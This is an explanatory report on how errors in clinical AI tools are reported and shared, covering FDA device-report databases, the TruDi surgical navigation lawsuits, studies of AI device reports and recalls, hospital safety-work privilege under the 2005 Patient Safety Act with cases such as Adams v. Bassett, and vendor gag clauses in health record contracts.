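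Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. Integra says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any injury. Both suits were still under way when Reuters published its report.

Acclarent also says in its court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Part 803 requires manufacturers, but not distributors, to report incidents. However, Part 803 counts a company as a manufacturer if it writes the specifications for a device that another company makes for it to distribute. Acclarent's defence therefore doesn't settle what it had to report.

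Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. Integra says he is no longer a TruDi consultant. The payments are not evidence that he did anything wrong. But a surgeon is often the only person who can say what a navigation system showed, so a hospital investigating an error should know whether the manufacturer is paying that surgeon.

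### Did the AI cause the increase?

The increase is large even after allowing for the longer period. Eight reports in about three years is two or three a year, while 100 reports in about four years is about 25 a year. But the FDA warns against using device reports to measure how often something goes wrong or whether it is becoming more common.

Reuters does not report how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, which is the most important missing number. If they used it ten times as often after 2021, the risk per operation may not have changed.

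Publicity and lawsuits may also prompt people to report events that they would once have ignored. The database can contain several records of the same event. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, it will contain four if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report the event.

Reports can also undercount injuries, because the FDA lets some manufacturers cover many events in one report. Health Law Advisor's *Obscure FDA Device Reporting Exemptions Draw Patient and Provider Concern* describes an exemption for makers of pelvic mesh implants, under which one public injury report could have hundreds of alleged injuries attached. The FDA ended its main summary programme in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new BMJ study that found manufacturers were still filing summaries under exemptions the agency had not made public.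 In 11% of the summaries, the manufacturer had wrongly indicated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. These examples concern devices in general, not TruDi, but they show how far the number of reports can differ from the number of injuries.

Even if TruDi became more dangerous, the AI may not be the reason. The AI feature that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans a route, while most of the injury reports are about where the system showed the instruments to be. If the AI mislabels a structure, an instrument could appear to be in a safe place when it isn't. But a fault in tracking the instrument, or in aligning the scan with the patient's head, could have the same result without any AI. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know whether the AI feature was on, which version was running, what the screen showed and where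 the instrument really was.

Integra is right that the reports don't prove the AI caused harm, but they don't rule it out either. They are still a good reason to investigate. The FDA says that clusters of reports can point to unknown risks, and this cluster includes two strokes.

### What the courts and the surgeon kept private

Some of the evidence that could help answer the question is not public. According to a court filing, Ralph's lawyer argued that the surgeon's notes prove he did not realise how close he was to the carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. If so, the notes may help show what the surgeon believed TruDi was indicating. Reuters could not read them because a judge had issued a protective order, which limits who may see material from a lawsuit. Another order covers the material submitted in support of Fernihough's claims.

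Courts can use protective orders to keep a patient's medical history private or to protect a company's commercial secrets. Reuters does not say which reason applied in either case, so the two orders don't show that patient confidentiality prevented safety lessons from being shared.

Dean's lawyer said that Dean could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation. HIPAA does generally stop a surgeon from discussing a patient with a journalist unless the patient authorises it, even if she has already spoken in public, as Ralph had in an interview about her recovery. Ralph could give that authorisation, but the lawsuits would still give Dean a strong reason to say nothing.

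HIPAA was less of an obstacle to the FDA and the manufacturer, which were best placed to investigate. Because TruDi is a medical device, a hospital could have sent them the relevant parts of the surgical records without the patient's authorization. According to Fernihough's suit, an Acclarent representative was even in the operating room when her artery burst. Other hospitals that use TruDi had no similar right to the records.

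### What other device reports contain

TruDi is one of many AI products in the database. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable, but they could also include AI errors that the reporter did not recognise.

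Some reports identify the product and the fault clearly enough to be useful. One from June 2025 alleged that the AI in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound product, mislabeled parts of the fetus. It did not describe any harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, said that the report does not indicate a safety issue. Other hospitals could still have used the report to check the labels on their own scans without knowing the patient's identity.

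Reports about Medtronic's heart monitors were harder to interpret. At least 16 claimed that the AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or data display problems, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Its explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that Medtronic withheld the details to protect patient privacy.

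#### The study of 943 reports

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. All the devices had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is similar to one already on sale.

They state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This doesn't match their own breakdown by product category, in which the two largest categories account for 594 reports, or 63%, and the four largest for 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated. The two leading products are a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and the Dario blood glucose monitor, which patients use at home. Most of the database's AI reports therefore concerned products that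 have little in common with a fracture detector or a sepsis alarm.

Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of those two products may simply report more diligently, so the reports don't show that the products are especially bad. A short list of reports doesn't show that a product is safe, either. A platform for monitoring patients' heart signals had only two reports, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

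About 91% of the 943 reports described malfunctions, 9% described injuries and two described deaths. Both death reports either stated that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved. Babic and colleagues reasonably conclude that these two reports were misclassified.

Babic and colleagues' criticism of another report is less convincing. A hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, software that analyses blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. The result was wrong because an analyst made a mistake. They argue that "injury" was an inaccurate label because the software was not at fault. But Part 803 explicitly includes user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the company had good reason to file the report as it did. The case is also useful to other hospitals, which need to know that a person's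 mistake can affect a result they might attribute to the software.

An earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which Babic and colleagues summarise, found that user errors and the way people apply AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. A database that recorded only faults in the algorithm would omit these cases.

Even the full text of a report often doesn't show whether AI was involved. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers reviewed 429 reports and found that 34.5% contained too little information to tell.

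#### Recalls

Recalls are another way to find faulty AI devices. Reuters reports that, in an August 2025 letter in JAMA Health Forum, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

A recall notice is about a product, so it can warn hospitals without describing any patient. But it usually comes after someone has recognised a problem and persuaded the company to act. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of AI errors, because a company can recall an AI device over a fault in its hardware or labelling.

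### Which gaps come from privacy

Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, the most striking gap they identified. This seems to result from the design of the reporting form rather than from privacy rules. The FDA's list of database fields places location in a section of the form for hospitals and importers. The public files leave that section empty for voluntary reports, and a manufacturer's report may not contain it. The location field is also missing from 90.1% of reports on other devices.

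The location field uses general codes such as "operating room", "radiology department" or "patient's home" rather than naming the hospital, so publishing it would rarely identify anyone. It would be useful in reports about AI, because a tool that works well in a radiology department may do worse in an emergency room with different patients and less experienced image readers.

The next largest gap was whether the reporter was a health professional. Babic and colleagues say this was missing from 73% of reports on AI devices and 43% of device reports overall, though their counts for AI devices come to 65%. Here too, the public files contain no answer for voluntary reports. For mandatory reports, federal regulations (eCFR) require hospitals to state whether the original reporter is a health professional and to give the reporter's occupation. The FDA deletes the reporter's name, but its database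 has a code for the occupation.

Sometimes a report lacks information because the company could not get it. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 21.9% of the wider sample. Patients at home have no duty to take part in an investigation. In one case, a Dario user refused to help the company investigate, and in another, the company tried several times to reach the user and got no answer.

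Reporters also choose codes that reveal very little. In the BMJ study that Kenner describes, 57% of the summary reports used a code for an event with no identified device or use problem, and 38% used one for insufficient information about the device problem. Across all devices, openFDA counted almost 73,000 uses of the first code and about 18,000 of the second in four months of 2026. Reporters also indicated about 15,000 times that no suitable code was available. A reporter who picks a vague code may still have written a detailed description, but anyone who searches by code for a pattern of AI errors will miss it.

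#### Errors that are not malfunctions

Better forms would still miss errors that nobody is required to report. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, even though no single case proves it.

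A hospital can find this kind of error only by comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients. The same applies when a tool's accuracy drifts or when the tool works worse for one ethnic group than another. Part 803 asks hospitals and manufacturers to report individual events, so a gradual decline may never produce a report. A doctor who finds a tool useless may also ignore it, which protects that doctor's patients but leaves the manufacturer and other hospitals unaware of the problem.

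Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have substantially updated a device's training data or changed the conditions in which hospitals use it. These reports would not need to describe individual patients, but they would not replace incident reports, because a manufacturer may not notice that a hospital's patients have changed.

The gaps therefore have quite different causes.

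| What is missing from public reports | Main cause | Does patient privacy explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare diagnosis or other identifying detail | The FDA removes it | Yes |
| The hospital's name | The FDA withholds it | Partly, since this also protects the hospital |
| Confidential details of how the algorithm works | The FDA removes trade secrets | No |
| The kind of place where the event happened | The form does not require it from everyone | No |
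| The reporter's profession | Public files omit it from voluntary reports, and others leave it blank | No |
| What went wrong with the device | The reporter does not know or picks a vague code | Usually not |
| A gradual loss of accuracy | Part 803 covers individual events | No |

Babic and colleagues counted empty fields, not passages the FDA had deleted, so their figures don't measure how much useful information redaction removes. Searching reports on AI devices for the two deletion codes could give a rough estimate. It would also show whether the FDA deletes text more often to protect patients or companies.

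### What the new database changes

The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026 to combine reports it had kept in seven databases. The agency said AEMS would publish reports in real time and replace MAUDE by the end of May.

Moving device reports from MAUDE to AEMS took longer than planned. On May 7, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) still described what users should expect once the reports arrived. In late July, the FDA's data page still said that they would become available in AEMS during 2026. The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August, so MAUDE was evidently still receiving new reports after the FDA's planned replacement date.

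Researchers have good reason to want a replacement for MAUDE. Boldrick and Fitzgerald explain that a search covers only the past ten years and returns at most 500 records, and that many of the fields in a report are not searchable. Anyone repeating Reuters' count for a different set of AI devices would have to work around these limits or download the raw files.

AEMS does not change who has to report or what they have to include. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that current reporting obligations remain in place. Hospitals still do not have to report malfunctions, and a gradual loss of accuracy still does not count as an event. The FDA will also continue to withhold information that identifies patients. Real-time publication may make this harder, because a reader can more easily match a report to a patient if the report appears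 while the operation is still in the local news.

FDA staff also have to read the reports and decide which ones to follow up, and the agency has lost many of its AI specialists. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that a unit that writes policy on AI devices lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. A health department spokesperson said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others and is still recruiting specialists.

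#### Lawyers as readers

Easier searching will help plaintiffs' lawyers as well as hospitals. Morgan Lewis advises companies to monitor how their products appear in AEMS and to prepare for more questions from outsiders who can now analyse the data. It also warns of legal and reputational risks if people misinterpret trends. A company would worry about a trend like the TruDi counts, because a lawyer can tell a jury "eight before, 100 after" much more easily than a defendant can explain why the FDA advises against the comparison.

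A company cannot lawfully leave out a mandatory report, but it has some freedom in how it writes one. It could describe the event briefly, deny that the device was responsible and omit an engineer's suspicion about the algorithm. Such omissions would matter especially for AI, because the standard codes are often uninformative and the written description may be the only place a reader could learn what the software did.

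Searchable reports could also push companies to write more detailed ones. If a lawsuit later reveals that a company's engineers had identified a fault, a vague report from the same month will look like concealment. Hospitals and journalists could also find the vague report more easily and compare it with fuller reports on similar products. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger. Researchers could find out by comparing the length and detail of manufacturers' descriptions from before and after their reports moved to AEMS.

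## Legal privilege for safety reports and the Adams v. Bassett ruling

Anyone, including a patient's lawyer, can read a manufacturer's device report. A hospital's own account of an error is harder to obtain. A 2005 federal law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, makes much of a hospital's safety work privileged, so the hospital can refuse to produce it in a lawsuit. The Act also makes this material confidential, so a hospital can break the law by sharing it. As a result, a hospital that carefully investigates an AI error may be unable to send its findings to the software's manufacturer.

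### What the 2005 Act protects

Many states have their own privilege for peer review, in which health professionals assess one another's work. These privileges vary and can be narrow. Pennsylvania's, for example, covers only reviews by professional health care providers. Congress wanted the same protection across the country, and it wanted hospitals to learn from each other. *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital* (Beck, 2026), a Pennsylvania appeal ruling, quotes the Senate report on the bill, which says that professionals should "share their experiences with others in order to prevent similar occurrences".

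Hospitals take part voluntarily, by contracting with a PSO. A PSO must have contracts with more than one provider and cannot be a health insurer. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* calls the protected material patient safety work product, and a document can qualify in any of three ways:

1. A provider prepares it for reporting to a PSO and does report it.
2. A PSO develops it for its own safety activities.
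3. It contains or reveals the deliberations or analysis of a patient safety evaluation system, or reveals that someone made a report through one.

A patient safety evaluation system is a hospital's process for collecting, managing or analysing information to report to a PSO. In practice, it is often a database and the committee that uses it.

The Act does not cover medical records, bills or any other original record of a patient or provider. It also excludes information that a hospital keeps separately from its evaluation system, and sending a copy to a PSO does not change that. Hospitals must still make the reports and keep the records that other laws require. In the case of the man whose penicillin allergy the AI scribe left out, the recording, the transcript and both versions of the note are almost certainly original records, so his lawyer could demand them. But the Act can protect the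 safety committee's account of why the allergy disappeared.

Protected material is exempt from subpoenas, freedom of information requests and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Courts generally cannot admit it as evidence. The main exception is for criminal cases, where the material can be used only after a judge has examined it in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

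A separate confidentiality rule binds the hospital itself. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per act for anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product without a valid exception.

### Sending the analysis to the vendor

Suppose the hospital's committee finds that the scribe had the allergy in its transcript but left it out when drafting the note, and that the doctor signed the note unread at the end of an overbooked clinic. The committee writes up these findings within the hospital's evaluation system and reports them to a PSO. The hospital then wants to show the analysis to the vendor.

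HIPAA allows the vendor to receive the relevant patient information as a business associate, but the 2005 Act is stricter in one respect. HIPAA protects the patient's identity, while the 2005 Act also protects the identities of the hospital, the doctor and whoever reported the error. Under the U.S. Code, work product is identifiable if it would reveal any of these identities.

#### Regulated products and contractors

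A provider may disclose work product to the FDA if it concerns a product or activity that the FDA regulates. The Act also does not change mandatory device reporting, so a hospital cannot use the privilege as a reason not to file a report. HHS's regulations, in 42 CFR Part 3, appear to extend the exception to companies that must report to the FDA about such a product. If so, the maker of fracture software could receive a hospital's full analysis of a missed fracture.

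A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a device, so its vendor has no such duty to report and this exception is unlikely to help. The regulations also appear to let a provider share work product with a contractor that carries out patient safety activities on its behalf. A company hired to write notes does not obviously fit that description. The hospital could add safety analysis to the vendor's contract, but it would have to do so before the error, or negotiate afterwards with a company that may be worried about its own liability.

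Even if the vendor qualified, it could not simply forward the analysis to its other customers, because work product generally stays privileged and confidential after it is shared. This protects the hospital, which does not waive the privilege by disclosing the analysis, but it can keep the warning from the people at other hospitals who most need it.

#### Leaving out the provider

A hospital may also disclose material that neither assesses the quality of an identifiable provider's care nor describes what that provider did or failed to do. This exception suits a purely technical finding. For example, the hospital could tell the vendor that a particular version of its software omitted an allergy from the draft even though the transcript included it.

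It would have to leave out the doctor who signed the note unread, because doctors count as providers under the Act. It would also have to leave out the overbooked clinic. The vendor might be able to display allergies more prominently, or make doctors confirm them before signing, but only if it knows that doctors are missing them. Errors in clinical AI often involve a person who trusted the software, so an accurate account of the software alone can be incomplete.

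Alternatively, the hospital can remove everything that identifies a provider, a patient or a reporter. The account then becomes nonidentifiable work product, which the hospital may give to anyone. It can still name the scribe, since a software company is not ordinarily a provider. It can also include the unread note, since it may describe an unnamed doctor at an unnamed hospital. But the vendor has logs of its customers' visits and could probably work out which hospital sent the account, so a cautious lawyer may doubt that it is nonidentifiable to the vendor.

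Disclosing a nonidentifiable version has a cost too. That version loses its legal protection, although the full analysis behind it does not.

The exception that looks simplest lets a hospital disclose identifiable work product if every provider identified in it agrees. For the missing allergy, that might mean the hospital, the doctor who signed the note and the colleague who prescribed amoxicillin. The colleague may have little objection, but the doctor who signed the note has good reason to refuse.

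#### Writing a second analysis

The 2005 Act does not stop a hospital from investigating the same error again outside its evaluation system. The hospital may share that second analysis with the vendor, subject to HIPAA and its contracts, but the Act would not keep the analysis out of court.

| What the hospital sends the scribe's vendor | Does the 2005 Act allow it? | Could the patient's lawyer obtain it? |
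|---|---|---|
| The recording, transcript and notes | Yes, because the Act does not cover original records | Yes |
| The full analysis | If every identified provider agrees, or possibly if the vendor does safety work for the hospital under contract | Generally no |
| Findings about the software alone | Yes | Generally no |
| A version that identifies no provider, patient or reporter | Yes | Yes, once the hospital has disclosed it |
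| A second analysis from outside the evaluation system | Yes | Yes, unless another privilege applies |

The hospital therefore has several lawful ways to warn the vendor, and the vendor could learn much from the original records alone. But each requires someone to separate protected from unprotected material, and the document that is easiest to share is also the most useful to a plaintiff. A hospital's lawyer could reasonably advise sending the full analysis to the PSO and nothing to anyone else.

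The PSO can then pass on the lesson, because the Act allows it to develop and share safety recommendations. The Act also requires HHS to maintain a network of databases for nonidentifiable reports and to publish the trends. Hospitals using the same scribe might eventually receive a recommendation to check allergies in AI-drafted notes, but only if their PSO or the national network had enough reports that identified the product.

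### Adams v. Bassett

The privilege is worth these restrictions only if courts uphold it. A New York appeals court considered it on April 30, 2026, in a case that did not involve AI or medical malpractice. In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (Corcoran, 2026), a nursing assistant in a secure psychiatric unit claimed that Bassett had unlawfully fired him for reporting unsafe conditions. He wanted two incident reports, one that he had written in June 2022 and one that a member of the security staff had written that July, after the incident that led to his dismissal.

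Staff had filed both reports in RL6, Bassett's electronic reporting system. Bassett refused to produce them, citing New York's privilege for medical review and the 2005 Act. The trial judge read the reports in private and sided with Bassett. The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered Bassett to hand over the reports.

#### Why the state privilege failed

New York's privilege protects records of medical review and quality assurance, but a hospital must prove that a particular document belongs to such a review. Bassett relied on a sworn statement from a vice president, who said staff used RL6 to report falls, reactions to medication, employee injuries, "all near miss events" and other incidents, but did not mention the two reports in question. The court concluded that some of these kinds of incidents related to medical review and others did not.

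Every RL6 form included a standard sentence declaring the form confidential quality assurance material. The court gave that sentence no weight without evidence that anyone had reviewed the reports for quality assurance. Bassett also conceded that neither report had gone to a quality assurance or peer review committee.

#### Why the federal privilege failed

The court called it "doubtful" that the 2005 Act applied to a claim under state law, but assumed that it did. It then held that the privilege covered only statements that a provider had prepared for a PSO and reported to one. Bassett had not shown that a PSO had received and reviewed the reports, so it lost on this point as well.

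In *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), the law firm Wilson Elser objects that Bassett had not relied on the reporting route. The hospital had claimed protection only for deliberations and analysis, which the statute does not require it to report to anyone. The firm attributes the court's doubt about state claims to the parties' failure to argue the point.

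The firm reads the statute correctly. The court described only the first of the three routes, and even that route requires a hospital to report a document, not to prove the PSO reviewed it. The doubt about state claims is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which bars discovery in state civil proceedings "notwithstanding any other provision" of state law.

The correct test would have been fairer to Bassett, but Bassett could still easily have lost. Someone's first account of an incident is not obviously deliberation or analysis, and the vice president's statement did not connect either report to any analysis.

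The facts also make Bassett an unsympathetic defender of the Act, which forbids a provider to punish an employee who reports a concern in good faith and intends the report to reach a PSO. Had Bassett's claim of privilege succeeded, Adams could not have used his own safety report to show why he lost his job. He argued that public policy weighed against applying either privilege to whistleblowers, but the court did not need to decide this. On May 5, Wilson Elser wrote that it was still unclear whether Bassett would pursue the case further.

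A nurse who notices that an AI scribe has left out an allergy will probably report it in a general incident system like RL6, which also records falls and staff injuries. After Adams, a New York hospital cannot assume that the system's name or a printed warning will protect that report. To protect it, the hospital needs a record of what happened to the report after it was filed.

### Courts that went further, and courts that disagree

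The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Ungurian v. Beyzman* (2020) shows how a hospital can lose privilege over a more thorough investigation. A mother sued over her son's care during a 2018 procedure to remove kidney stones, alleging that negligence had left him totally and permanently incapacitated. She wanted the event report that a nurse anaesthetist wrote the same day. She also wanted the root cause analysis, an investigation into why the event happened, which a hospital committee finished five weeks later.

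The hospital had a patient safety organization (PSO), an evaluation system and a written policy on reporting events. But its sworn statement said only that the system held information that "may" be reported to the PSO. The court concluded that staff could have written the event report for another purpose. The hospital claimed in its appeal brief that it had sent the report to the PSO, but it had not said so in the sworn statement.

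The hospital had a stronger claim to privilege for the root cause analysis, because it swore that it had sent this document to the PSO. But it had not stated that it developed the analysis for that purpose, and its chief quality officer had discussed the analysis by email with a medical director at its insurer. The hospital admitted that the email referred specifically to the analysis. The court took this to mean that the analysis existed outside the evaluation system, so it rejected the claim.

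State peer review law did not protect the hospital's documents either. The hospital never identified the members of the committee behind the root cause analysis, so it could not show that they were health professionals. One doctor's review lost protection partly because his Pennsylvania licence had expired in 2014. The minutes of another committee lost protection because the committee included members of the local community, whom a hospital might well want to consult about safety.

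The ruling on the email is a serious problem for anyone who wants hospitals to talk to AI vendors. If discussing an analysis with an insurer can show that the analysis exists outside the system, discussing it with a software company might too. Under the Act, a permitted disclosure does not waive the privilege, but the court did not discuss that provision. A hospital could argue that its message to a vendor fell within an exception, but it would be doing so during a lawsuit, after it had sent the message.

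The *Amicus Brief In Support of Petition for Allowance of Appeal* argued that the court had invented a rule that documents must exist solely for reporting to a PSO. A federal appeals court later rejected such a rule in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (Brasher, 2024). In that case, a doctor whom BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors alleged discrimination and wanted the files on colleagues who had also made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge had ordered BayCare to produce the files because it also used them for internal purposes such as peer review.

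The appeals court found nothing in the statute to support that reasoning. It held that analysis within an evaluation system can be privileged whether or not the hospital reports it, and it told the trial judge to reconsider. It also relied on HHS's 2008 rule, which allows a provider to use work product for any purpose within its own legal entity. A hospital's AI specialists can therefore read the safety committee's analysis without endangering the privilege.

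HHS has advised providers to maintain two systems, one for protected safety work and one for records that other laws require. BayCare did this, and never used files from its safety database to meet an outside reporting duty. Hospitals that create a separate database of AI problems will need to decide which of the two systems it belongs to. Joyce and colleagues describe a central repository for AI concerns that are not safety events, such as poor usability, which could easily end up holding copies of protected analyses.

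#### Pennsylvania changes direction

In March 2026, six weeks before Adams, the Pennsylvania court reached a very different result in Griffin. A hospital had mixed up fetal remains after a pregnancy loss, and the parents received ashes that were probably from the placenta. A hospital vice president told the mother about the mistake by phone. The hospital then refused to give the parents three internal documents about how it happened.

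The hospital admitted it had sent none of the three documents to its PSO. As Beck explains, this ruled out privilege through the reporting route but not through the route for deliberations and analysis. The judges read the documents, confirmed they contained analysis and accepted the hospital's evidence that it had kept them only within its evaluation system. The mistake had not affected the mother's medical care, but the majority thought the same failure could delay a diagnosis if a laboratory lost tissue that needed testing. The parents were entitled to a fourth document, which the hospital had prepared for the state's reporting system.

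One judge, Murray (2026), dissented on the federal privilege in *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital*. She objected that the majority had relied on the hospital's own description of its documents, which she said was "no less self-serving" under federal law than under state law. She also argued that the documents had no bearing on patient safety because nobody was ever going to test the remains.

In December 2025, Kentucky's highest court protected a root cause analysis of a patient's fall in hospital. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* says the court distinguished privileged safety work from routine reporting to regulators. According to Mealey's *Ky. High Court* (2026), the privilege covered even the factual parts of the analysis.

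| Case | Who wanted the documents | Documents in dispute | Reported to a PSO? | Did the federal privilege apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungurian (Pennsylvania, 2020) | An injured patient's mother | An event report and a root cause analysis | The hospital swore that it had sent the analysis, but not the event report | No |
| BayCare (federal, 2024) | A dismissed doctor | Quality files and referral logs | Not necessary | The trial judge had to reconsider |
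| Kitchen (Kentucky, 2025) | A patient who fell | A root cause analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Griffin (Pennsylvania, March 2026) | The parents | Three internal analyses | No | Yes |
| Adams (New York, April 2026) | A dismissed nursing assistant | Two incident reports | Not shown | No |

Much of the variation comes from the evidence. Hospitals did better when they could show how their system worked and where each document belonged in it, and analyses fared better than first reports. But Griffin and Adams conflict on whether unreported analysis qualifies for privilege, so a hospital group operating in several states has to plan for the less favourable answer.

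This uncertainty probably discourages sharing more than it discourages reporting. A hospital can reduce its risk by sending more to its PSO, because every court in the table would count that in its favour. Sending an analysis to a vendor has no such benefit, and Ungurian suggests it could do harm.

### Does fear of lawsuits suppress reporting?

The Act is based on the assumption that people will report more if a court cannot use their reports against them. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* argues the same, warning that discovery in lawsuits could stifle the sharing of safety information. This is plausible, since a doctor who has just injured a patient has good reason to consider how a report could be used in court. It is much less clear how many reports this fear prevents.

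The HHS inspector general's findings suggest that other causes matter more than fear of lawsuits. The Act was 13 years old when hospitals missed about half of the harm events in that study, often because staff did not see them as harm. Lawsuits were not among the recorded reasons for missed external reports. This doesn't rule out fear, since people are unlikely to tell an official that they didn't file a report because they were afraid of being sued.

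The 2020 loss in Ungurian does not seem to have greatly discouraged hospitals from reporting, since Pennsylvania's patient safety database passed 300,000 reports for the first time in 2024. This is only rough evidence, because Pennsylvania requires hospitals to make those reports and has a separate privilege for them. Voluntary reports to PSOs would be a better measure. Researchers could compare them before and after the ruling, in Pennsylvania and in neighbouring states, if PSOs were willing to release the counts.

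#### When AI is involved

An AI error might be more frightening to report than an ordinary one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes research by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in 2026 in *npj Digital Public Health*, on how the public reacts to harm in hospitals. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when the harm involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. The Institute of Metabolic Science, which took part in the research, reports that they were also more likely to file complaints.

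A second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task with limited oversight. In the second, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. People blamed the hospital significantly less in the third arrangement and said they were less likely to complain.

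These are reactions to described events, so they do not measure how many injured patients sue, let alone how many clinicians stay silent. A real patient would also have to find out that AI was involved, which is often difficult. If people are more willing to sue over AI, a hospital has a reason to avoid investigating the software's role, or to emphasise the doctor's part in any account that a court might see. Other hospitals would then be told that a doctor was careless and would not learn that the product was faulty.

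The software can also be evidence against the doctor. AJMC (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 adults read one of two versions of a case about a patient with a possible stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible damage. The versions differed in how the radiologist had worked with the AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that this workflow affected how liable people thought the radiologist was. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, said such findings could help a hospital decide whether to settle a case.

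A hospital that keeps a full record of its AI's output therefore cannot know whom the record will help. It may partly excuse the doctor if the software was wrong, but it may decide the case for the patient if the doctor overruled software that was right. Either way, it is likely to be an original record, which the 2005 Act would not protect.

### What patients lose, and what liability protection could change

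Privilege harms the patient who wants to know what happened. Murray cites the long-standing view that courts should allow a privilege only when it serves a public good that outweighs the search for the truth. Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that reports of these incidents were not patient safety work product, because the state constitution required hospitals to disclose them. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), a lower appeals court held that the federal Act overrode patients' constitutional right to see a hospital's safety event report, and asked the state's Supreme Court to consider the question.

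Defenders of the privilege can reply that patients keep the evidence they would have had anyway, because they can still obtain the medical record and their lawyers can question the staff. The privilege only denies them the findings of an investigation that the hospital might never have conducted if a court could use it.

That reply is weaker when AI is involved. A patient can read a signed note without learning that software drafted it, and an X-ray report may not mention that an algorithm flagged nothing. The man with the penicillin allergy would have to know that an AI scribe was used before he could ask for its transcript, and by then the vendor might have deleted it. The hospital's analysis may be the only document that connects his reaction to the software. If courts protect even the factual parts of that analysis, as Kentucky's did, he may never learn of the connection.

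Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider liability protection but do not say what form it should take. Protecting only the act of sharing would leave the patient free to sue over the injury using the original records, whereas protecting the hospital from liability for the injury itself would take away the patient's claim. There is little evidence that so large a concession would produce many more reports.

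The narrower rule is easier to justify because it addresses a gap in existing law. Hospitals already have a protected way to tell a PSO about an AI error, but they have no clear and protected way to tell a scribe's vendor or another hospital how the software and the doctor failed together. Congress could create one and require hospitals that use it to tell the patient that AI was involved and to preserve the recording and logs.

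HHS might be able to do part of this without Congress. The Act lets the department permit further disclosures that it considers necessary for business operations and consistent with the Act's goals. A rule permitting disclosure to vendors of clinical software that is not a device would give those vendors roughly the access that device manufacturers appear to have. The rule would not require hospitals to disclose anything, and it would not override contracts, since the Act allows the parties to agree to stricter confidentiality than the law requires.

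## Vendor contracts that restrict talk of software faults

A hospital can promise a vendor more secrecy than any law requires. A gag clause in the contract can therefore stop the hospital from discussing a software error, even if it has recognised the error, removed the patient's identity and accepted the risk of a lawsuit. The best evidence about these clauses concerns electronic health record (EHR) software, which hospitals use to keep patients' charts. Federal rules now restrict gag clauses for most EHR software but leave out much of clinical AI.

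### Gag clauses in health record contracts

In 2015 Darius Tahir, a reporter at Politico, obtained 11 contracts that health care providers in three states had signed with six record vendors, including Epic and Cerner. According to *Investigation reveals ‘gag clauses’ built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* in Becker's Hospital Review, 10 of the 11 had clauses that could prevent providers from disclosing much of what they knew about using the software. The vendors replied that the clauses protected only intellectual property and were rarely invoked. Doctors, researchers and members of Congress said the clauses stifled discussion of faults, including some that could kill patients.

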